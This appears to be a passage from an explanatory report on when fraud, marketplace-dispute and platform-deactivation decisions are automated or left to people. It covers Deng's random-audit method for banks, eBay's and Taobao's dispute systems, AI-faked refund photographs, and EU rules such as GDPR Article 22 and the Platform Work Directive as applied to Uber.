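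In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proposes that a bank automate decisions on payments in a given range of fraud scores only when recent random audits support it. The bank first sets a limit, for example that no more than 2% of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent. It then randomly selects a fixed share of all payments, regardless of score, and has staff find out whether each one was fraudulent.

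Once the results are in, the bank counts the frauds among the audited payments in a given range of scores. The sample may understate the true fraud rate by chance, so the bank calculates an upper bound on that rate, which is higher when the sample is small. It then adds an allowance for any rise in fraud since the audited payments took place. If the total is within the limit, the bank can approve payments in that range automatically; otherwise, analysts continue to review them. Automatic blocking must pass the same test, but with a limit on the share of blocked payments that are legitimate.

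Deng illustrates this with one day's decision in a test on real online purchases. The bank had audited 6,643 low-scoring payments and found that 85, or about 1.3%, were fraudulent. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the bank could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments automatically. Staff had to decide the other 490 and audit 308 of the approved ones, so they handled 798 payments, or 24% of the total. Of the automatic approvals, 1.5% later turned out to be fraudulent.

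### Why past labels cannot guarantee present risk

The day's decision was based on the assumption that fraud had not increased since the audits, which were 15 days old on average. Deng proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

The proof compares two possible worlds with the same history of payments, scores, audits and labels so far. The payments that the bank is about to approve automatically are all legitimate in the first world and all fraudulent in the second. The bank has the same information in both, so any procedure based on it leads to the same decision. The procedure therefore cannot guarantee a low fraud rate among these payments, since the rate is 100% in the second world.

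This argument shows that more data about the past cannot replace a judgement about how quickly fraud can change, although no bank faces a risk this extreme and the same argument would apply to almost any prediction. If the bank makes that judgement before looking at the audit results, and the judgement is right, Deng's method limits the chance of wrongly automating any range to a level the bank chooses in advance.

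The protection can fail badly if the bank sets its allowance too low. Deng simulated a range of scores whose true error rate had risen just above the limit. With the correct allowance, the bank wrongly automated the range at most 4% of the time. This rose to as much as 61% when the allowance was half what it should have been, and to almost 100% with no allowance. Too large an allowance is safer but lets the bank automate little.

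Deng also tried to estimate a suitable allowance from historical data but had too few audits to get a useful answer. In the example above, the gap between 1.906% and 2% leaves room for the fraud rate to rise by about 0.006 percentage points a day. A manager would have to decide whether that is enough, and it is hard to see how she could know.

### Audits use the time that automation saves

Audits give the bank the evidence it needs to automate, but they also take analysts' time. For the online purchases, with results arriving after three days, staff examined 27.0% of all payments when the bank audited 5%. Auditing 10% reduced that share to 23.2%, because the extra evidence let the bank automate more. The share rose to 29.5% at a 20% audit rate and 37.6% at 30%, because most of the payments that could be automated already were, so further audits mainly added work.

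Deng's main evaluation uses three public datasets. The table gives the results if fraud does not change between the audits and the decision.

| Dataset | Share audited | Limit on fraud among automatic approvals | Automated | Examined by staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS (online purchases) | 10% | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline (card payments) | 20% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ (Bitcoin transactions) | 30% | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

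The last two columns add up to more than 100% because staff also audit some of the automated payments. On Elliptic++, staff would still have to examine 43% of the transactions with 81% of decisions automated, so a manager who planned for a fifth of the staff would have too few. These figures are averages, and the workload is higher at peak times. On the card payments, staff had to examine every payment in at least one hour in twenty.

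The automated share falls quickly if the bank allows for change over time. An allowance of 1% of the limit per period reduces it to 53.0% on IEEE-CIS, 40.5% on ULB-Worldline and 73.8% on Elliptic++. A period is a day for the online purchases and an hour for the card payments. An allowance of 10% reduces the automated share to zero on all three datasets.

Average fraud among the automatic approvals stayed within the limit on every dataset. It also did so under a simpler policy that set its thresholds only once, and this policy sent staff 29% of card payments instead of 46%. These data therefore don't show that fresh audits prevented any harm. The reason to use fresh audits is the guarantee, which would matter most if fraud changed suddenly, as it did for Bank of America in 2020.

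Deng simulated the audits and the delays because public datasets do not include them. The simulated audits are always correct, unlike those of real analysts. Their results arrive after three hours because the card data cover only two days, while a real investigation may take days. In a run with 10% of card payments audited, the evidence was good enough to automate something 25% of the time when results were immediate, but only 3% of the time when they took seven hours. A bank that relies on slow disputes for its labels should expect less automation than the table shows.

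The underlying idea is still useful without Deng's mathematics. If Michigan had contacted 100 randomly chosen people whom MiDAS had accused of fraud, it would probably have had to clear most of them, and it could have switched the system off within weeks instead of two years.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The $40 in the worked example is the bank's cost for a wrongful block. It excludes the harm to the customer, who may be unable to pay her rent or stranded at a petrol station. If the bank included her loss and put the total at $200, it would approve everything below about 6.8% and block only above about 79%. The approval limit rises because analysts also block some legitimate payments, so even a review puts the customer at some risk.

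At the original upper limit of 39.5%, the bank would block about three legitimate payments for every two frauds. Deng sets a much stricter standard, allowing at most 5% of automatically blocked payments to be legitimate. Only the Bitcoin data met it. For the online purchases and the card payments, the evidence was never strong enough to block anything automatically, so every block would have needed an analyst. Before adopting the cheaper rule, a bank should ask whether it would be willing to explain it to the customers whose payments it blocks. In any case, it may have a legal duty to investigate on behalf of some of them.

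FiFAR notes that someone wrongly refused an account may also lose access to credit, but it doesn't put a figure on this harm. The fraud model alone wrongly rejected older applicants about three times as often as younger ones. When the team included every type of analyst, assigning cases at random widened this gap slightly, while the methods that predicted analysts' errors narrowed it to about 2.7 times at best. The total cost of errors doesn't reveal this gap because it doesn't record which applicants were affected.

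Zeimarani and colleagues assume that each wrongful block costs 50 reais plus 2% of the payment. With a good fraud model, wrongful blocks add little to the total cost. But in a test with a very poor model, the rule with fixed limits blocked about 423,000 legitimate transfers. Fraud and wrongful blocks together cost nearly eight times the amount the fraudsters tried to steal, so letting every transfer through would have cost the bank far less.

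The probability of fraud also depends on the bank's rules, because fraudsters adapt to them, but the arithmetic assumes it is fixed. If a bank approves small payments to familiar shops without a review, criminals can discover this by trying a few and then send many more. The score for such payments stays low until labels arrive and the bank retrains its model, and in the meantime analysts don't see them.

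Random audits help here because a fraudster cannot design a payment to avoid them, but they are slow to reveal new fraud. In Deng's example, the evidence covered several weeks of payments, so a wave of fraud that began yesterday would barely affect the average. In a Brazilian case that Zeimarani and colleagues used to build their simulation, criminals took 863,000 reais from five victims and moved it through four layers of accounts in under five hours.

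## Buyer–seller disputes on eBay and Alibaba

A marketplace that settles a dispute usually takes money from one of its own customers and gives it to another, whereas a bank that stops a fraudulent payment hurts only the criminal. Someone has to bear the $600 loss on the broken camera, and the marketplace will lose business if either buyers or sellers decide that such losses always fall on them. A shop knows what it packed, but the marketplace never saw the camera and has to rely on photographs and stories from two people with opposed interests, either of whom can fake the evidence.

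The marketplace also has its own interests. Rule, who directed online dispute resolution at eBay, described the company in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (2010) as a third party that neither buys nor sells anything, but conceded in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017) that users rarely see it as impartial. eBay charges sellers fees, chooses which listings to promote, suspends accounts, and needs buyers to feel safe enough to come back.

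### eBay's steps from complaint to decision

About 1% of purchases on eBay led to a problem, which by 2010 meant more than 60 million disputes a year. With 1,000 mediators, each would have had 60,000 cases a year, so Rule's team wrote software to handle the disputes and kept people for exceptions. *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) describes how the system worked at that time.

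A buyer first filled in a form to say whether the item had failed to arrive or didn't match its listing, and what she wanted done about it. eBay wrote the opening message from her answers and didn't let her add her own words, because it had found from its records that an angry first message usually spoiled the conversation. The seller could write freely, since he already had the money and wanted to avoid a bad review. If they hadn't agreed after three business days, the buyer could ask eBay to decide.

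Software decided some of the simplest cases. According to ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015), eBay confirmed that algorithms handled certain British cases by the same process that its staff would have followed. ChannelX suggests that these were cases such as those where the seller had no tracking number. Without one, the seller can't show that the parcel arrived, even if it did, and a clerk would have no further evidence to consider. A rule about tracking settles who bears the loss without accusing anyone of fraud, unlike Michigan's treatment of unanswered questionnaires.

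Staff decided the remaining cases and told the buyer within 48 hours whether she would get a refund. They could refund only the price and original postage, so if a phone's faulty battery set fire to her home, she had to go to court for the damage. This limit made quick decisions more tolerable, because a mistake cost the loser about $75 on average when an item hadn't arrived and $100 when it wasn't as described.

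The appeals Rule describes arose in another kind of dispute, where a winning bidder didn't pay. The seller could give the buyer a strike, and eBay suspended buyers who collected too many strikes in too short a time. Software ran the process and granted every buyer's first appeal, without telling buyers that what they wrote made no difference. Employees looked only at later appeals. Since 98% of appeals were against a first strike, staff reviewed a few thousand a year by Rule's count, or tens of thousands according to Del Duca and colleagues. Giving everyone the benefit of the doubt once took less work than finding out who deserved it, and a second strike is better evidence of a bad buyer than a first.

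In 2010, Rule put the share of disputes resolved entirely by software at 90%, though software didn't judge all of these. Tens of millions of cases a year were about unpaid items, where the seller lost a fee of 1% or 2% of the price. In many others, the buyer and seller reached an agreement themselves, using eBay's forms and messages. Ethan Katsh, who ran eBay's first trial of online dispute resolution in 1999, says in Judiciary UK's *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)* that the trial's 200 disputes probably took more human effort than the later 60 million. He can't have meant it literally, because the 10% that software didn't resolve would still be 6 million cases a year for staff.

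eBay paid most attention to human judgement where a lot of money was at stake. Car dealers complained that buyers threatened them with bad reviews unless they threw in something extra, and one bad review could cost a dealer more than $1,000 in lost sales. From 2005 eBay worked on a process in which outside experts, who had to understand car repairs, decided whether a review was fair. The person who complained paid $130. eBay assigned cases to three firms in turn, so that a dealer couldn't choose the firm most likely to side with him. Few people would pay $130 to argue about a $75 parcel.

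Some of the most effective work prevented disputes from arising. When eBay made sellers state their return terms more fully in each listing, disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in a quarter. Rule reports no comparison of staff decisions with any other method, so his account is good evidence that the system could handle the volume of disputes, but not that its staff judged them well.

### Alibaba's juries of users

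Alibaba had its users judge some disputes instead. In 2012 it set up the Taobao Public Jury for sellers who thought Taobao had punished them unfairly, and in 2013 it extended the jury to buyers' complaints. *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes*, an article on Alibaba's news site Alizila, presents the jurors as a way to relieve the 400 or so employees who handled complaints. A former employee who helped design the system told Liu, in *You Be the Judge*, that the caseload was not the main reason. The employee said Taobao found some disputes too complicated to resolve alone and thought involving users would be fairer.

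By the end of 2018, jurors had decided 16 million cases. *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms* (Kwan, Yang and Zhang, 2024) covers 618,329 of them, all disputes over purchases between June 2016 and February 2018. A juror had to have used Taobao for at least a year, have a good credit record there, and pass an exam on the type of case. Jurors were unpaid. Each saw the evidence without the names and voted without talking to the others. The first side to reach seven votes won, so a case needed between seven and 13 jurors. For parts of the period, Taobao required 16 votes instead. Taobao enforced the verdict, for example by taking the refund from the seller's deposit. Cases that depended on sensitive personal information went to employees.

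The median case took 73 minutes under the seven-vote rule and 22 hours under the 16-vote rule, compared with three or four days when Taobao's staff decided. Human decisions can therefore be quick if enough people are available to make them.

Sellers complained that juries were biased because about 80% of jurors were buyers. Kwan and colleagues tested this by comparing buyers and sellers who voted on the same case. Jurors who were sellers were about four percentage points more likely to vote for the seller, which is a relative increase of about 10% because only 40% of all votes went to sellers. The gap was roughly a third wider in cases where the first few votes had been close. It also widened after jurors learned that their own side had lost more cases than they thought it should.

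The gap was 23 points among jurors with no experience, and the study reports that it shrinks by 95% at the median level of experience, measured across votes rather than jurors. Half of the votes came from jurors who had each decided more than about 10,000 cases, while the median juror decided three in the whole period. By the study's formula, the median juror would still show a gap of about 14 points. The system worked because the most active 1% of jurors, about 1,550 people, cast over 70% of the votes, so they seem more like unpaid complaints staff than a jury of ordinary shoppers.

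To see how often bias changed a verdict, Kwan and colleagues simulated the juries, then treated every juror as a buyer or every juror as a seller. The table shows the result and how much other arrangements would change it.

| Arrangement | If only seller jurors are biased | If only buyer jurors are biased |
|---|---|---|
| Seven votes to win | 0.3% of verdicts affected | 2.2% of verdicts affected |
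| Sixteen votes to win | 5% fewer affected | 17% fewer |
| Cases split 3–2 after five votes go to experienced jurors | 71% fewer | 41% fewer |
| Twice as many new jurors | 15% more | 17% more |

Adding jurors helps little because the extra ones are less experienced. Sending cases with close votes to more experienced people works much better. Only about 18% of cases would need this, and a company could apply the same rule when AI reviewers disagree.

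### Whether human judges are fairer

The jury data only partly support the claim that people judge disputes more fairly than machines. Jurors favoured their own side, although practice and majority voting removed most of the effect on verdicts. Kwan and colleagues had no record of who was in the right, so they could not detect a prejudice that buyers and sellers share, such as sympathy for whoever writes better. Some of the gap between buyers' and sellers' votes may not be prejudice, since a seller may recognise a dishonest complaint that a buyer would believe. Fewer than 100 of the cases are marked as appealed, which suggests that most losers either accepted the verdict or thought an appeal wasn't worth the trouble.

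Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison with AI in *CyberJurors*. They asked AI models to predict the verdicts in 6,000 real disputes, each decided by 17 volunteer jurors on a platform they don't name. In one dispute, the seller of a vacuum cleaner had a video of it charging normally before the sale. The jury believed the buyer, who reported a fault as soon as the vacuum arrived and filmed the battery at 2%.

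Fourteen models working alone matched the jury in 41% to 64% of cases. Sellers won 62.6% of the disputes, so always siding with the seller would have matched the jury more often than 12 of the 14 models did. The models leaned towards buyers. The scores of Gemini 3 Pro, the best single model, imply that it agreed with the jury in about 82% of the cases buyers won but only 53% of those sellers won, assuming the test cases had the same mix of winners as the full collection.

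Sun and colleagues did better with 17 simulated jurors. Each one identified the point in dispute, looked for relevant evidence, and compared the two sides. They also received guidelines drawn from earlier verdicts and could discuss the case for up to three rounds. The system matched the human jury in 73% of cases overall and in more than 80% of the easiest ones. But in a group of cases that the human jurors had decided by 11 votes to 6, it matched them in only 37% after the first round and about 46% after discussion.

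These figures measure agreement, not fairness, and newer models would probably score higher. Still, they are a reason to teach a general-purpose model the platform's conventions before using it as a judge. Just adding the rules to the prompt raised one model's score from 54% to 59%. Conventions also differ between sites. Buyers won about 62% of the Taobao cases, almost the reverse of their share in this collection, so a model that has learned from one marketplace could be badly wrong on another.

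### Faked photographs and automated claims

Both the juries and the models assume the pictures are real. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a clothes seller, Li Ran, who agreed to refund a customer if the customer cut up the garment instead of returning it. The customer's photograph showed a suspiciously neat zigzag cut, and the garment's bow and pattern were missing. When Li pointed this out, the customer dropped the request, but renewed it the next day and asked the platform to step in. The platform paid the refund over Li's objection.

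Wang Jialin, a lawyer quoted in the article, says sellers lose such cases because fakes are easy for buyers to make but hard to prove. Platforms compress uploaded pictures and may destroy the original data. Sellers who appeal often get scripted replies and mechanical checks. Another shop owner spent days on one claim, getting a packing video from the courier, consulting the police and contacting customer service.

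OECD's *AI-Generated Images Used for Fraudulent Refunds and Review Manipulation in Chinese E-Commerce* (2025) reports that sellers cheat too, with some using AI images to suppress bad reviews. Outside China, the second-hand marketplace Vinted was advising sellers in August 2026 on how to deal with buyers who cheat with AI, according to Benchmark.pl's *Oszukują na Vinted z pomocą AI. Platforma radzi, co powinni zrobić sprzedający* (2026).

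OECD's *Taobao and Tmall Deploy AI to Combat Fraudulent Refunds with Fake Images* (2026) describes how Taobao and its sister site Tmall responded with a model that detects AI-made or altered pictures. It helps merchants spot and report suspicious photographs. A flagged picture may indicate fraud but doesn't prove it, since an honest buyer might have used an AI tool to sharpen a blurred photograph. A real photograph can also show damage that the buyer caused.

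AI shopping agents could increase the number of disputes even if nobody forges anything. PayPal, which decides disputes over payments it handles, warns sellers about systems that automatically file claims, including false ones that an item never arrived, and notes that even a small error rate can produce many claims at that scale. eBay's process kept disputes down partly by requiring effort from buyers, who had to fill in a form, negotiate and choose to continue. An agent could do all this for every late parcel and escalate each case as soon as the rules allow. If disputes rose from 1% of purchases to 2%, eBay's 60 million would become 120 million. But a seller's agent could send the tracking record within seconds, which might settle more claims at that stage.

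PayPal says it applies the same criteria whether a person or an AI agent made the purchase. It checks whether the customer authorised the payment, whether the item arrived and whether the seller replied in time, and proof of delivery remains one of the most influential kinds of evidence. PayPal doesn't say which of these decisions it leaves to staff. Delivery records can settle many claims that a parcel never arrived, but they don't show the condition of the item inside. Faked photographs do the most harm in disputes about an item's condition.

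In the Workers' Daily article, Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, proposes that software do the first review of ordinary small claims. Claims involving large orders, new accounts or people who often ask for refunds would go to staff, who would compare the shipping video, the original product pictures and the courier's records.

### The argument for a human decision

One reason to give contested disputes to people is that records alone often can't settle them, as with the broken camera. A marketplace can reduce such cases by asking for better evidence, such as a packing video for expensive goods, but it can't eliminate them.

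Someone must then judge who is more believable and what would be fair. A marketplace could avoid this by fixing in advance who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the dispute, as with missing tracking numbers, but such a rule is harsh for damaged goods. Forgers will exploit a rule that always favors buyers, while one that always favors sellers leaves buyers with no protection against junk.

The argument also depends on people judging these cases better than AI does, or at least on losers accepting a person's decision more readily. Li Ran noticed the missing bow because she knew the dress, although she also used an AI tool to check the picture. Her case supports review by someone who knows the goods, not by any available clerk. Bain's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025) argues that customers put up with a refusal from a person but not with the same refusal from a bot. Bain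 gives no data for this and expects customers to adjust over time. If it is right, this matters more in disputes than in customer service, because one side of a dispute always gets a refusal.

Finally, the improvement must be worth its cost. A $6 review, the price in the fraud example, is reasonable for a $100 dispute but not for one over a $5 magazine. The claim that people judge better is still the weakest part of the argument, because no marketplace has published a test in which staff and a well-instructed model decided the same disputes and someone then established what had actually happened.

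### Speed and consistency in small disputes

Rule argues that most users want a fair result quickly, with the same policy applied to everyone, rather than deliberation, because they are strangers who will probably never trade again. Waiting three weeks for a careful decision about $40 annoys a buyer more than the extra care helps. Consistency also lets sellers plan. If they know they will lose every dispute over a parcel without tracking, they can pay for tracking. Rule designed eBay's system and later ran a company that sold similar ones, so he had reasons to favor this conclusion, but he also drew on eBay's user surveys and hundreds of millions of disputes.

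For a single small dispute between honest people, he is probably right. An occasional mistake costs little, and a busy seller can treat it as an expense. The answer works less well against people who study the rules. A court in Hunan convicted a man of fraud for using AI to make fresh durians and other expensive fruit look rotten, claiming refunds on more than 100 orders, and reselling the fruit. The orders totaled over 16,000 yuan, an average of roughly 160 yuan (a little over $20) each. No sensible limit on value would have sent any of them to staff, and a consistent system would have refunded him every time.

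The limit should therefore depend on a person's history as well as the size of the claim. Wu proposes sending frequent claimants' cases to staff, and eBay did something similar when it granted the first appeal and examined the second. Wang points out that a banned user can open another account, so a marketplace also has to compare pictures and addresses across accounts. It could then have staff audit a random sample of the claims it pays automatically, as Deng proposes for banks.

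## Suspended drivers and sellers: when the law requires a human decision

A seller who loses a dispute over a $600 camera can keep trading, but she may lose her living if the marketplace closes her account. A driver may also lose his living if a ride-hailing company removes him from its app. Several European Union laws require companies to involve a person in such decisions, and courts and regulators there have begun to examine what that person actually did.

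### Drivers deactivated for alleged fraud

Uber told a group of drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. It had no personal contact with them and did not hear their side, according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, to find out what data the company had used against them and how. Drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, brought a parallel case. Their requests included the "fraud probability score" that Ola had given them and its method of allocating journeys, according to WageIndicator.

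Article 22 of the GDPR was central to both cases. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of these decisions.

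Article 22 and the rights attached to it do not apply if a member of staff genuinely took part in the decision. So the drivers had to argue that their dismissals were automated, while Uber argued that its staff had made the decisions. The rule gives companies a reason to involve a person, however little that person does. Europe's data protection authorities foresaw this in their joint guidelines. According to the passage quoted in Zwenneblog (2022), a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account. The blog adds that the intervention must not be just symbolic.

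In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that people had made Uber's decisions. It ruled against Ola on one fully automated decision and ordered the company to explain the logic behind it. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was harder on Uber in April 2023. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company argued that software looked for signs of fraud and two members of a risk team in Kraków then examined each case under internal protocols. The court found that Uber had not shown that this human review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or figures of cases in which the team had contacted a driver after the first warning and temporary block and then decided on the basis of that conversation.

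The court found only that Uber had failed to prove that the drivers were guilty or that the team in Kraków had read what it approved. Putting the burden of proof on the company is reasonable, because only it has the records of what its reviewers looked at.

The court also treated several other processes at the two companies as automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices and calculating fraud scores. It largely granted the drivers' requests for information, but this did not give them their accounts back (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). The companies had two months to comply or face daily fines (Lomas, 2023, *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*). According to the drivers' union, Uber had to disclose the factors behind its decisions and, at an aggregate level, their relative weight (ADCU, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*).

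Uber replied that it had flagged the accounts because of "very specific circumstances", that human teams had reviewed them, and that disclosing more would reveal trade secrets (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands*). The Court of Appeal had already rejected the trade secrets argument. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply in two drivers' cases, plus €4,000 for each further day (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

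Companies have a real reason to keep their detection limits secret, since a driver who knows exactly how long a detour must be to set off an alarm can stay just below that length. But a company can tell a driver which trips it objects to without revealing the limit, and if it doesn't, he can't respond.

### What makes a review real

The guidelines say the reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. She also needs enough time to do so.

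Suppose the software flags a driver named Karim because eleven of his trips last month were much longer than the suggested route. A competent reviewer can read a location trace and tell a detour from a GPS error. It helps if she knows Karim's city or knows how to find out that a bridge was closed for two weeks. A reviewer in another country can learn this, but not from a protocol that only requires her to confirm that the trips were too long.

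She has authority if she can clear Karim as easily as she can deactivate him. The procedure that Michigan's consultants suggested would fail this test, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the computer's result.

The reviewer also needs Karim's account, as Michigan's examiners needed the claimants'. He might explain that a passenger asked him to stop at a pharmacy on five of the trips. If she sees only the score and the traces that produced it, she can do little except repeat the calculation. This is why the missing conversations counted against Uber.

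A team of ten working eight-hour days has 4,800 minutes a day for reviews. If the software flags 160 drivers a day, each can have half an hour, which is enough for a phone call. If it flags 2,000, each gets less than two and a half minutes. A manager can therefore change the kind of review drivers get just by making the software more sensitive, even if the reviewers and their powers stay the same.

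In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that reviewers nearly always follow could count as an automated decision, even if a person gives the final approval.

How often reviewers disagree with the software is hard to interpret alone as a test of the review. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. These are workers' own reports, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. A team that upheld 99% of a company's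 flags would be rubber-stamping if nearly half were wrong, but could be doing excellent work if 99% were right. To tell the difference, the company would need experienced reviewers to recheck a random sample of cases without knowing the first result.

### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022, following complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations.

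CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority therefore did not have to decide, as the court did in 2023, whether a review was good enough. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first (Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026)).

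Uber disputes much of this and has appealed. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours or accepting trips without meaning to complete them, were usually brief. It says a person always reviewed these cases before permanent deactivation, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number is too narrow a basis for judging the fine, because the case covered several years and included temporary suspensions, which may have affected many more people.

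The argument about brief suspensions is stronger, because a company that suspects fraud may need to act within minutes and can restore the account later. The district court thought in 2021 that a temporary block did not affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The Dutch authority disagreed, because a blocked driver earns nothing through the app. Restoring the account doesn't replace those lost earnings, so the suspension is only partly reversible. A company could make it more reversible by paying cleared drivers their average earnings for the hours they missed, much as American banks must provisionally refund a disputed payment if they want longer to investigate. That would also give the company a reason to investigate quickly.

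### Rules for complaints, platform work and high-risk AI

Three more EU laws require human involvement, each at a different point.

Marketplace sellers can complain under Article 20 (reproduced in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It applies when a platform removes or hides something a user posted, stops her earning money from it, or suspends or closes her account, on the grounds that what she posted is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The first decision may be entirely automatic. For at least six months afterwards, the platform must let her complain electronically and free of charge. It must reverse the decision if the complaint shows it was unfounded, and tell her about other remedies, including out-of-court settlement. It must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and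 not by automated means alone.

Supervising an AI agent is less than deciding each case, so it may not satisfy the ban on purely automated decisions. A marketplace might let an agent answer complaints while one lawyer samples its replies, and say that she supervises them all. But the replies she never opened would seem to rest on automation alone. Read literally, the ban also covers decisions in the user's favour. A marketplace that automatically granted every first appeal against a suspension, as eBay did with strikes, would need staff to supervise the process, even though users who win their appeals don't need that protection.

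The article has gaps as well. It concerns what users post, so it may not help a buyer whom a marketplace suspends for claiming too many refunds. It also exempts small platforms. Uber's drivers may not be able to use it either, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber provided a transport service and not just an online one.

Drivers have more to gain from the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024). It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, and its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees. It doesn't cover sites where non-professionals resell goods. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate someone's account or contract, or to do something equally harmful, "shall be taken by a human being".

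The directive thus requires a human decision for every suspension, and Article 10(5) makes no exception for short or urgent ones. If a thief takes over a driver's account at three in the morning, the platform needs someone awake to suspend it. A large company can afford night staff, but a small one may have to choose between breaking the rule and letting the thief use the account until staff arrive.

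Article 10(5) does not specify what the person making the decision must know, but Article 10(2) sets requirements for the people who oversee the automated systems and evaluate their effects. They must have the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform must employ enough of them and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job, a protection that few other rules on human oversight provide.

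Article 11 adds rights for the worker. The platform must give them written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect. They can discuss the facts with a contact person, who must also be competent, trained and authorised to do the job. If they request a review, the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, compensate them.

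These rights apply to decisions that automated systems take or support. This closes the loophole in Article 22, because a platform can no longer avoid its duty to explain a decision by adding a clerk at the end of the process.

The deadlines can conflict. If a platform wrongly suspends Karim on 1 March and he asks for a review on 10 March, it has until 24 March to answer him. But Article 11 also requires it to correct an unlawful decision within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", which seems to mean by 15 March. Article 11 also excludes "business users", a category from a 2019 regulation that covers people who offer goods or services to consumers through online intermediaries in the course of business. Some self-employed workers may therefore be entitled to a human decision under Article 10 but not to a review under Article 11.

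Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except in some uses of biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match.

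The list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether to end a working relationship, monitoring workers' performance, and granting or reclaiming public benefits. A system like Michigan's would probably qualify if a European government used it. Software that suspends marketplace sellers generally isn't on the list, and the entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

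| Rule | Who is protected | When the person acts | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone facing a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Before the decision or, where an exception allows automation, after it on request | Change the outcome after considering all relevant data |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Users of online platforms, including sellers, whose posts or accounts the platform restricts | After the decision, if the user complains | Supervise the decision on the complaint, with suitable qualifications |
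| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | People who work through platforms, employed or not | Before a suspension or similar measure takes effect | Take the decision; overseers must also be able to override the system |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The same people, except "business users" | After the decision | Explain and discuss the facts and reasons, with competence, training and authority |
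| AI Act, Article 14 | People affected by high-risk AI systems | At any time while the system is in use | Understand the system, override its output and stop it |

None of these rules requires a person to make the small decisions an app makes all day, such as which driver gets a ride and what it pays. Rechtspraak's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises a collective action in the Netherlands alleging that Uber breaks the law by automating these decisions. Having a person approve each ride would bring the service to a halt. Explaining the decisions to drivers and regularly checking them for unfair patterns would help drivers more than human approval would.

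### The Platform Work Directive at its deadline

EU governments had to turn the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, that only four of the 27 had done so: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Using the same figures, Haász (2026) adds in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that about ten more had completed consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive.

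The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. France had a draft in progress, but its labour minister had said it would be late. The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026)). The Court of Justice can fine governments that don't, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

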